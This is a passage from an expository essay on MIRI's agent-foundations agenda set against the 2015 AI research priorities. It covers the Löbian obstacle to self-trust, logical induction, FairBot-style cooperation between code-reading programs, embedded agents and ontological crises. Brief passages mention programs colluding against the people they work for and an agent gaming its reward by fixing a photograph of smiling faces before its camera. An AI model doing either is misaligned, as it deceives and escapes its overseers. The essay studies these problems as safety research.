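The one-word change in the title is an accident, but it happens to match an omission in the sentence, which is about two similar formal systems, neither smarter than the other. The preceding sentence does mention systems that improve themselves, perhaps many times, and cites Vinge. But a reader of the 2015 priorities would not learn that a system cannot check all of its successor's actions in advance, or why.

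This makes no difference to the theorem itself, since the obstacle arises between two identical agents, but it does affect which solutions are acceptable. A good test case is *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, roughly meaning that they take the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour, because any policy that includes self-modification is only as good as one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification.

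An agent can get around Löb's theorem by settling all its future actions at the start. This fails the Vingean principle, because the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it has not yet worked out. Demski and colleagues call the approach "not very satisfying", though a reader who had only the 2015 sentence might accept it as a solution.

### Reasoning without proofs

Russell and his co-authors also left out the agenda's reason for using formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein offer logic as a model of high-confidence reasoning, and they say that practical agents will have to reason about smarter successors under uncertainty. The 2015 priorities present the obstacle as a limit on formal verification tools, which makes it easier for someone who doubts that advanced AI will run on proofs to conclude that the problem will not arise.

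Whether that conclusion is right depends on how much of the difficulty remains outside formal logic, and some of it does. To get round the Löbian obstacle, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and others designed a system in 2013 that assigns probabilities to statements. Fallenstein then showed that the procrastination paradox arises in that system in almost the same form.

The theorem can apply to belief as well as proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions on an agent's beliefs that together produce it. The agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, it believes that it believes them, and it believes everything that the logic itself can prove. These conditions are part of the standard logics of knowledge and belief in economics, philosophy and computer science. Adding sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs makes those logics inconsistent.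 In a logic of knowledge, for example, whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows this about itself, which is step 2 with "knows" in place of "proves". The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the result.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on this. Their second theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, which is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. They show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only by assuming that its separate choices already fit together well. They say this means the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not because of how it decides.

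In its strict form, the obstacle depends on proofs, or on beliefs that behave like proofs. Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid it, but they still need a good reason to trust a smarter successor, and so far the theorems have mostly assumed that such a reason exists. The remaining problem is narrower than the agenda might suggest but broader than the 2015 sentence describes.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as a reason no self-improving system can fully certify its successor, and proposes a construction that requires only approximate trust over a limited period. This may be enough for a designer who can tolerate a small chance of error at each step, though these chances add up over a very long series of modifications.

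### Who does the verifying

The 2015 slogan for verification is "Did I build the system right?", where "I" is a human engineer. In MIRI's problem, the agent itself needs the answer, because it is about to build something. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write of the "verifiability" of systems that modify themselves but don't specify who would verify them, and most readers from formal methods would picture a team of people with a proof checker.

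The engineers can face the same obstacle as the agent if they want to prove, before they switch the system on, that it will stay safe through any number of modifications. They cannot inspect versions that do not yet exist, so they have to argue that each version will approve only safe successors. For this they need to know that anything the later versions prove is true. If a later version reasons in a system as strong as the engineers' own mathematics, Löb's theorem prevents the engineers from proving this.

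Demski and colleagues also treat the two cases as one problem. They say that one agent trusts another when it would not want to modify the other, even if it had the chance. For an AI and its successor, this is the tiling problem, and for people and an AI, it is a version of the alignment problem, which they think is perhaps even more important.

But people can reason in a stronger system than the machine's, as T1 is stronger than T0, and prove that everything the machine proves is true. This gives them an advantage if the engineers keep the proof checker fixed and let the machine change everything else. It doesn't help if the machine itself must approve a successor as strong as itself, since the machine will still lack the proof and will never make the change.

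Computer scientists outside MIRI's circle have taken up this idea. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), an invited paper at a leading logic conference, Nada Amin of Harvard considers programs that can inspect and rewrite the rules by which they run. Researchers had largely given up on such programs because nobody could reason about what they would do. Amin thinks this can change now that proof checkers work at scale and language models can write proofs. In her scheme, anyone, including a language model, may propose a modification but must supply evidence that a small trusted "gate" can check.

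Her example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One accepted modification lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" gives 24. A computer-checked proof shows that everything that worked before still works the same way; for example, 1 + 2 is still 3. The gate rejects another modification that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

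This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the gate requires only a proof that each change leaves earlier results intact. The system never has to prove that all its future proofs will be correct. The engineers can show once, from outside the system, that any number of accepted changes will preserve this property. The guarantee is much weaker than the one MIRI wanted, since it does not cover whether the new behaviour is any good.

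The difficulty returns if the gate can change too. Amin allows for this with a tower of levels, where a program can change each gate only through the one above it. She lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions and cites Solomon Feferman's 1962 study of sequences of formal systems, in which each system adds axioms about the reliability of the ones before it. The chain from T0 to T3 is a short sequence of this kind. The reply about human designers is therefore strongest for a machine that can replace every part of itself, including its checker. If the checker is fixed, it matters a good deal that people do the verifying.

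### The survey's second entry

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* returns to the problem under validity, in its subsection on goal stability. The survey describes it as plausible that an AI would keep its goals as it improves itself, much as a person would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

The Löbian obstacle affects an agent that already wants its successor to keep its goals. The agent has written the successor's code with that in mind, but cannot prove that the successor will act on those goals correctly. Another agent could have the opposite problem. It could prove how its successors will behave, but have no interest in preserving the goals that its designers meant to give it.

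The first research question in the subsection is about "self-trusting agents", and it restores much of what the 2015 priorities left out. The agent decides whether to modify itself or hand the decision to a modified copy. It may reason by formal logic or probability, and it has to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The compilers add that the agent need not be practical, and they would welcome an equivalent of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run.

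The survey's next question is how to structure an agent "so that we can be sure" it will not deliberately change its goals or create more powerful agents with different ones. Here it is people who need the assurance. The survey presents the two questions together without noting this difference.

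## Logical uncertainty, decision theory and embedded agents under validity

A parent agent cannot work out everything a smarter successor will do. Reasoners also cannot always predict much simpler things, including machines whose every part they know. The rest of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put under validity, starts from these limits. Textbook theories of belief and choice describe an agent that has unlimited time to think and stands outside the world it thinks about. No real machine is like that, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted theories for agents that could exist.

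### Knowing the machine but not the result

Soares and Fallenstein explain logical uncertainty with a closed box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated chain of moving parts that carries a ball from the input chute to one of the output chutes. A reasoner who doesn't know which machine is in the box can't be sure where the ball will come out, and ordinary probability theory handles this uncertainty well. But the theory describes reasoners who know every consequence of what they know, so a reasoner with the machine's complete plans would also know where the ball comes out. A real reasoner with the plans may still not know, because tracing the ball through the machine would take too long.

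This second kind of ignorance is logical uncertainty. An agent can reduce it by thinking more, without any new observation, whereas thinking can't reveal how an unseen coin landed. Soares and Fallenstein believe nearly all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, since it arises whenever an agent considers what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Logical Induction* that ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Let *d* be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that *d* is true. In logic, every statement implies any true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies *d*. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of *d* as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never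 calculated a digit of π.

### Probabilities for sentences

To make the problem manageable, Soares and Fallenstein consider reasoners that assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano Arithmetic. The language is expressive enough to include a sentence that is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute.

The standard account of consistent probabilities of this kind goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman's work in 1964. In a complete theory, every sentence is either true or false. The reasoner spreads its probability over the complete theories that contain no contradiction, and a sentence's probability is the total probability of the theories in which it is true. Probabilities assigned this way are called coherent.

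Suppose sentence A implies sentence B, but the reasoner has not yet noticed.

| A | B | Weight before the reasoner finds the implication | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| False | True | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| False | False | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| True | False | 0.10 | 0 |

At first the reasoner assigns some probability to a combination that cannot occur. When it finds the proof, it discards that combination and scales up the probabilities of the others. Its probability for A falls from 0.28 to 0.20, and its probability for B rises from 0.63 to 0.70. The probabilities in the last column are coherent, unlike those in the column before it.

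Nobody can do this for a whole language, because there are infinitely many sentences and the reasoner would have to discard every contradictory combination, however long the proof of the contradiction. A reasoner with limited time will always give some weight to impossible things.

The agenda's first problem here, "impossible possibilities", is how such a reasoner can approximate coherent probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein suggest the method in the table, keeping any combination that looks consistent so far and dropping it when a contradiction turns up. The second problem, "logical priors", is what the starting weights should be. Gödel's theorem shows that Peano Arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, so many complete theories extend it. A good prior would give that whole set of theories nonzero probability, and a computer could approximate the prior more and more closely. Marcus Hutter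 and colleagues defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein say part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which properties a prior should have or which are possible.

Recent work has clarified what is possible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any logic of evidence. Its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be within reach, ideally of a computer. They show that the demands conflict in a well-known framework that Gaifman developed with Marc Snir:

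1. The framework takes arithmetic to be about the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0.
2. Suppose that some formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities.
3. Then "this sentence has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic.
4. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, so no formula defines the probabilities.

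A formula of arithmetic can describe anything a program computes, so no program computes these probabilities either. Mercier and colleagues then base the framework on what is provable instead of what is true, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. Soares and Fallenstein had asked only for a prior that a limited reasoner could approximate, so this does not rule out a solution to their problem. But the reasoner can never expect to reach the prior itself.

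### Two copies of one program

In decision theory, an agent lists its possible actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the best. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one of those actions, so asking what would happen if it took another means imagining that the program does something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of counterfactuals that describes such situations.

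Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more points whatever the other player does. Suppose the players are two copies of the same program that cannot affect each other. An agent that considers only the physical effects of its choice treats the other copy's action as fixed, so it defects. The other copy does the same, and each gets 1 point. But the copies can't choose differently, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each.

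If one copy cooperates, so does the other, but it is hard to say what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and about one that behaves the same way only 98% of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that counts the 98% match as a reason to cooperate expects 2.94 points from cooperating and 1.08 from defecting, but whether it may count the match is disputed. The problem also arises without copies, because an agent may deal with others who act on good predictions of what it will do.

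In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein were encouraged by new results on programs that can read each other's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, explains them with two programs. CliqueBot cooperates only with an opponent whose code matches its own character for character, so a change of formatting is enough to make it defect. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in Peano Arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but Löb's theorem gets them out. Let *p* be the statement that both cooperate:

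1. If Peano Arithmetic proves *p*, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate.
2. Peano Arithmetic can establish this from the two programs' code, so it proves □*p* → *p*.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves *p*, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, also lets two copies of FairBot cooperate. FairBot is safe from exploitation as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do. Another version searches only for proofs up to a certain length, and Levine lists as an open problem how high that limit must be for two copies to cooperate. He also warns that programs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for.

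This is only a partial answer to the agenda's question, because FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares its possible actions. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 points instead of 3. An agent that looks for its best action still needs to know what would happen if it did something else.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

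The agenda's problem of naturalized induction begins with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor receives one bit at a time from an unknown environment and guesses the next. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. It gives more weight to shorter programs, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one, and it drops programs that predict wrongly. The theory therefore specifies which environments are possible, their initial probabilities and how to score the predictor.

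In Solomonoff's theory, only a stream of bits connects the predictor to its environment. A real agent is made of the same stuff as the world around it, and that world can heat, break or switch off its hardware. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the same three answers for an agent inside its world. The agent's hypotheses should include only worlds that contain it, but nobody has said exactly what it means for a world to contain a given program, or which of those worlds are simplest.

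Solomonoff's own predictor shows how serious the gap is. No computer can run it, because it would have to consider every program. A world that contained it would therefore be uncomputable and not among its hypotheses. The same is true of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff's theory to an agent that acts as well as observes.

Two 2025 papers study versions of AIXI that are part of what they model. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most obvious repair, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The paper has some results that support the repair and some that count against it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses an oracle, an idealised device that answers the predictor's questions. The oracle has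 to answer as the predictor itself would, but the predictor's conclusions depend on the oracle. The paper proves that some predictor and oracle satisfy both conditions. This resolves the circularity, but only for an idealised agent, since nobody can build the oracle.

### One paragraph in the 2015 priorities

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and embedded agents in one paragraph. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that the foundations of reasoning and decision have many open problems, and that solving them may make very capable systems "much more reliable and predictable". They give four examples: reasoning with limited computing power, correlations between an AI's behaviour and that of its environment or other agents, reasoning by embedded agents, and uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

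The topic of limited computing power comes from work by Horvitz and Russell, not from MIRI. Russell and his co-authors describe it as "à la Horvitz and Russell" and cite a 1987 paper by Horvitz and a 1995 paper by Russell and Devika Subramanian. In this tradition, thinking uses limited time and computing power, so an agent has to decide what to think about and when to stop. A chess program, for example, must judge whether another minute of search is worth the time on its clock. Logical uncertainty is the other half of the problem, which is what the program should believe about the position in the meantime.

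Grouping MIRI's problems with this other work strengthens the case for them by presenting them as part of a subject that computer scientists had studied for decades. It also gives them some independent support, since seven of the twelve works that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite in this passage come from researchers outside MIRI. They add that the topics "appear deeply linked", citing the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass rather than MIRI.

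The 2015 priorities don't explain how the three problems are linked, but the agenda's examples make the links clear. An agent may not have time to work out whether a program in another language will act as it does, even though the answer depends only on the two pieces of code. An agent inside the world also can't calculate everything the world will do, because the world includes the agent doing the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein went further and made logical uncertainty a prerequisite for solving the other two problems.

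### Whether these are problems of validity

MIRI's three topics fit the validity scheme, with its assumptions φ about the environment and its requirements ψ on behaviour, in different ways.

Naturalized induction fits almost perfectly under φ, the assumptions about the environment. Solomonoff's results assume that the environment is separate from the predictor and that a program could produce it. The first assumption is false for any real machine, and nobody knows whether the second is true of the physical world.

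The prisoner's dilemma between copies is a problem with ψ. Engineers could prove that their program always takes the action with the best physical effects, and two copies of it would still get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Like the vacuum cleaner, the program does exactly what its makers required and disappoints them. But it is harder to say who made the mistake here, because people don't agree about what a good decision is the way they agree about what a clean floor is. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Soares and Fallenstein cite on this case, thought that defecting was rational despite the worse result.

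Logical uncertainty fits least well under validity. The best case for putting it there is that standard game theory and probability theory assume reasoners who know all the consequences of what they know. No real machine meets that assumption, so any guarantee that rests on these theories has a false φ. This stretches the scheme, because φ is supposed to be about the environment and this assumption is about the agent. Validity is still a better heading than verification. A software engineer might call the problem a verification failure, since the builders tried to make an ideal reasoner and failed, but no builder could have succeeded, so the mistake was to ask for one.

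A more serious objection is that nobody in 2015 could write down what good reasoning under logical uncertainty would be. "Did I build the right system?" is a useful question for someone who knows roughly what the right system would do. When Garrabrant and colleagues surveyed the subject a year later, they found it "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They listed 17 properties that people had wanted, going back to 1950 and earlier, and noted that some are incompatible. One is Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general rule, and no exceptions, should approach certainty that the rule always holds. No computable method can meet this requirement if its beliefs also become consistent in the long run.

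Russell had a possible reply in his own 1995 paper with Subramanian, which calls a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. This requirement can be written down and met. Russell and Subramanian worked it out for simple machines, using mail sorting as their example. But somebody must first specify the environments and the score. That is feasible for a mail-sorting machine, whereas for an agent that acts freely in the world it brings back the problem of naturalized induction. The definition also doesn't specify how confident the program should be about a digit of π. It rebuts the claim that no requirement is possible, but it isn't the requirement MIRI was looking for.

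*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* has almost the same paragraph, but with a warning where the article has a hopeful sentence about reliability. It says that building a powerful system without thoroughly understanding these issues might raise the risk of unintended consequences. Builders would lack tools that could have made the system more reliable, and would be "risking the collapse of shaky foundations". The warning is a better reason to work on problems that nobody can yet state as requirements, because builders who can't say what good reasoning is can't tell where their system's reasoning will fail. It is also closer to MIRI's view. Soares and Fallenstein think that decision methods with known flaws may be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system, which would then act badly in some situations even if its goals were good. The survey supports its warning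 only by argument, with no example of a real system that failed in this way.

### Logical induction

When MIRI announced its supporting paper on logical uncertainty in January 2015, it said that no satisfactory theory of the subject existed. Its researchers then aimed for a reasoner with two properties. The reasoner should respect logical relations between sentences, for example by not giving high probabilities to two claims that exclude each other. It should also use statistics where it has nothing better, for example by giving a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that they had achieved each property separately but found it difficult to get both at once.

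*Logical Induction* achieved both later in 2016. Soares was one of its five authors, all at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the work through the grant programme whose call for proposals had recommended the survey, so in this case money from the 2015 effort went to a problem on MIRI's list.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Four definitions lead to their criterion:

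- The *market* is a sequence of prices, one set for each day, that a computer can calculate.
- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proven sentences. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. An efficient trader must produce its strategy in polynomial time, which means that its thinking time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
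- To *exploit* the market is to have holdings whose value has a floor but no ceiling. The value is worked out on each day for every combination of true and false sentences that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. Traders are judged by what their holdings would be worth under each combination of truth values not yet ruled out. These combinations are the agenda's "impossible possibilities".

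Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by day 9 and could, as far as the theorems published by then show, lose it all. From day 10, every share is certain to be worth $1, and by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. This market is not a logical inductor, because the trader's profit grows without limit although it never risked more than $4.50.

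A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, and a theorem then shows that at least one of the two is true. It has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true. If the market let it repeat the trade indefinitely, the trader would exploit it. To avoid exploitation, the market's prices must therefore respect logical relations.

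One complication is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so traders would buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they would sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do nothing at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

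The main theorem is that for any deductive process, a computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion. Each day, the algorithm combines more of the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

The criterion alone implies that prices must converge, because if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. It also implies that the final prices are coherent and are never 0 or 1 for a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, which makes them a candidate for the logical prior that Soares and Fallenstein wanted. No computer can calculate these final prices, which agrees with what Mercier and colleagues found ten years later, but a computer can calculate each day's approximation to them.

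The market can also assign high probability to claims before they are proved. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists. The claim can be proved for any particular input by running the program. A logical inductor learns the pattern, and eventually it is nearly certain of the claim for input *n* by day *n*, however long the program would take to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start believing the rest. Logical inductors also trust their future beliefs more than their present ones in most cases, which formal provers cannot do.

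Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the 17 properties on their list: it is computable, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others followed from these, which is good evidence that the no-exploitation criterion describes something real about reasoning. Ordinary probability theory has similar support, because many sensible rules follow from refusing bets that are sure to lose.

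### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion largely answers the objection that there was no requirement whose validity could be assessed. It is a requirement ψ for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and the main theorem proves that an algorithm satisfies it. Researchers can now ask whether a reasoner that satisfies ψ is the right one to build.

By itself, the criterion allows some very bad reasoners. Only unlimited profits count as exploitation, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could assign high probability to 1 + 1 = 3 for the first million days. Their own algorithm is extremely slow, and no computer can work out in advance how long its beliefs will take to become good. They offer it as an ideal to learn from, like Solomonoff's predictor, and leave it to experiment whether a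 cut-down version with simple traders would work in practice. An engineer who wanted a guarantee about a particular machine would not get one from this work, though a mathematician might be content with it.

The algorithm also can't direct its effort towards sentences that bear on a particular conjecture. Horvitz and Russell worked on this problem of choosing what to compute, which remains separate from the problem of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a decision-making program could consult a logical inductor about which facts are likely to matter, but they call the idea speculative.

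In 2026, Levine still presents logical induction as an answer to how an agent should judge an unfamiliar program before it has a proof of what the program will do. Logical induction has made less difference to decision theory. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves. A year later there was a proof of the theorem, and in ordinary logic everything follows from its being false, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about what would follow before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this, and afterwards the probability it assigns to "the theorem is false" goes to zero. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Once it can prove that it will defect, "I cooperate" is as false as 1 = 2, and the agent can't reliably use the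 market to work out what its copy would have done if it had cooperated.

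## Ontological crises and value learning under validity

A good decision theory would help an agent choose between outcomes, but the agent also needs goals that make sense in the world it believes in. Goals can stop making sense when the agent learns more. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which he wrote at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI.

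An agent's ontology, in de Blanc's sense, is the model it uses to predict what its actions will do, including the states it thinks the world can be in. Programmers may define the agent's utility function over those states. If the agent later adopts a better model, the function may not assign a number to any of the new model's states, and the agent cannot plan until the function is translated. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. In quantum physics atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so a quantum model may not include them, and the agent no longer knows how to score a state.

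An agent could avoid such crises if its goals were only about its own observations, because the range of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, works this way. De Blanc rejects the idea because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward whenever its camera shows smiling faces. The agent could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and leave it there.

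### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc works with small models that have a finite number of states. The agent cannot see the state directly. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent makes an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state.

His procedure looks for a translation *f*, which gives, for each state of the new model, probabilities over the states of the old one. (De Blanc's own letter is φ, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use for something else.) The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *o* that it might correspond to:

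U_new(*s*) = Σ *f*(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

The procedure also needs a translation *g* from the old model to the new one. It judges *f* and *g* by how well each model can stand in for the other:

1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model with *f*.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back with *g*.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.
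5. Repeat this in the opposite direction, and check that both models still predict the same observations.

Each mismatch adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. A computer adjusts *f* and *g* in small steps to make the total penalty as small as it can. The observation terms in the paper's formula mistakenly multiply tables of incompatible sizes, but de Blanc's description in words is clear.

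In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search settled on different solutions from different starting points, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best one. The table shows the resulting *f*, with utilities for the agent's goal and for a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing in the third cell.

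| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure gives the intuitive answer for de Blanc's goal, which is that the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. But the translation loses information. If the agent moves right from the middle of the five cells, it will certainly reach cell 4, but a prediction that goes through the old model gives only a 36% chance of this and a 50% chance that the agent will jump straight to the right end. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true of most cells, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

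The last column shows a more basic limit. The old third cell was one step from the right end and two steps from the left. Cell 4 is the correct translation if the designers chose the old cell because it was next to the right end, but cell 3 is correct if they chose it because it was two steps from the left. The procedure compares only the structure of the two models, so it cannot account for the designers' reasons.

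De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

### Finding diamond in a model without atoms

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein cite de Blanc but state a different problem, ontology identification. They ask how an agent with goals in one vocabulary and a world model in another can find what the goals refer to in the model, and which kinds of model make this possible.

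To avoid philosophical questions, Soares and Fallenstein use the goal of making diamond, which they define as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the world model might be any computer program that reproduces what the agent has seen so far. Such a program may have no part labelled "atom", so the definition doesn't determine how much diamond the modelled world contains.

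An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces a model in which its goal made sense. Ontology identification is a problem even for an agent that never changes its model, because somebody has to connect the goal to the model. De Blanc could skip this step because he assumed that the programmers had written the first model and assigned the utilities by hand. The two problems overlap because the connection must also hold when the model changes.

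*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a failure of this kind. Programmers give a system that values diamond a tool for finding atoms in its world model. The system then develops a nuclear model, made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which the tool finds no carbon atoms. Every outcome the system considers likely now appears to contain no diamond, so it is indifferent between them and acts on the tiny remaining probability that atoms are fundamental.

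Suppose the system is 99.9% sure of the nuclear model and must choose between two factories. Factory A would make 80 tonnes of diamond if the nuclear model is right and 50 tonnes if atoms are fundamental. Factory B would make nothing if the nuclear model is right and 100 tonnes if atoms are fundamental. The tool counts no diamond under the nuclear model, so the system scores A at 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 tonnes and B at 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 tonnes. It therefore builds B, which will almost certainly make nothing.

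A chemist would say that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon nucleus. Soares suggests that a system might learn to do the same by reinterpreting its original training examples whenever it finds a better model. He thinks stating this formally will require new ideas. In particular, researchers would need to know how a machine can build models with several levels, because people rarely think about diamonds, or anything else, atom by atom.

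Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* describes obstacles that would remain even if a diamond-maker had unlimited computing power. For example, people may not know the fundamental physics of their own universe, in which case they could not define diamond in its terms.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Many successful AI agents are "model-free", meaning they learn directly which actions work and have no explicit world model to search, but the result applies to them too if they can generalise in this way. The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices, and the model must become more accurate as the agent gets better or takes on more complex goals. A capable agent therefore contains a model that ontology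 identification can work on, though the theorem does not show which parts of it correspond to diamond.

### Tegmark's souls

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark never mention ontological crises, but three of their research topics are closely related. Under validity, they ask how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would generalise "in radically new contexts" and how embedded agents should reason. Under verification, they ask for a general theory linking specifications to "physical states of affairs", so that engineers can apply formal tools to physical systems. This last topic is the closest to ontology identification, though they cite no source for it.

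For embedded agents they cite the report by Soares that sets out the diamond problem, which MIRI released on 22 January 2015. For "radically new contexts" they cite a short workshop paper by one of their own number, Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The paper has little to do with machine learning. Its subject is whether a superintelligent machine would keep its goals, and it argues as follows:

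1. An AI with almost any goal has reason both to keep that goal and to improve its model of the world.
2. A better model may show that the goal is misguided, meaningless or undefined, so the two aims can conflict.
3. The only goals sure to stay well defined, however much the AI learns, are those stated in physical quantities, such as entropy or the arrangement of particles.
4. Nobody has found a goal of this kind that people would actually want.

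Tegmark illustrates the conflict with an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark also considers the goal of maximising the amount of consciousness in the universe, but objects that it would favour 10 billion people in unbearable suffering over 9 billion happy ones.

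The third step is the weakest. De Blanc's temperature example was a goal about atoms, and a change in physics was enough to undermine it. Tegmark himself sets quantum effects aside when he says a truly well-defined goal would specify an arrangement of particles. Ordinary concepts can also survive a change of theory without a definition in fundamental terms, as when people went on asking for glasses of water after they learned about hydrogen and oxygen.

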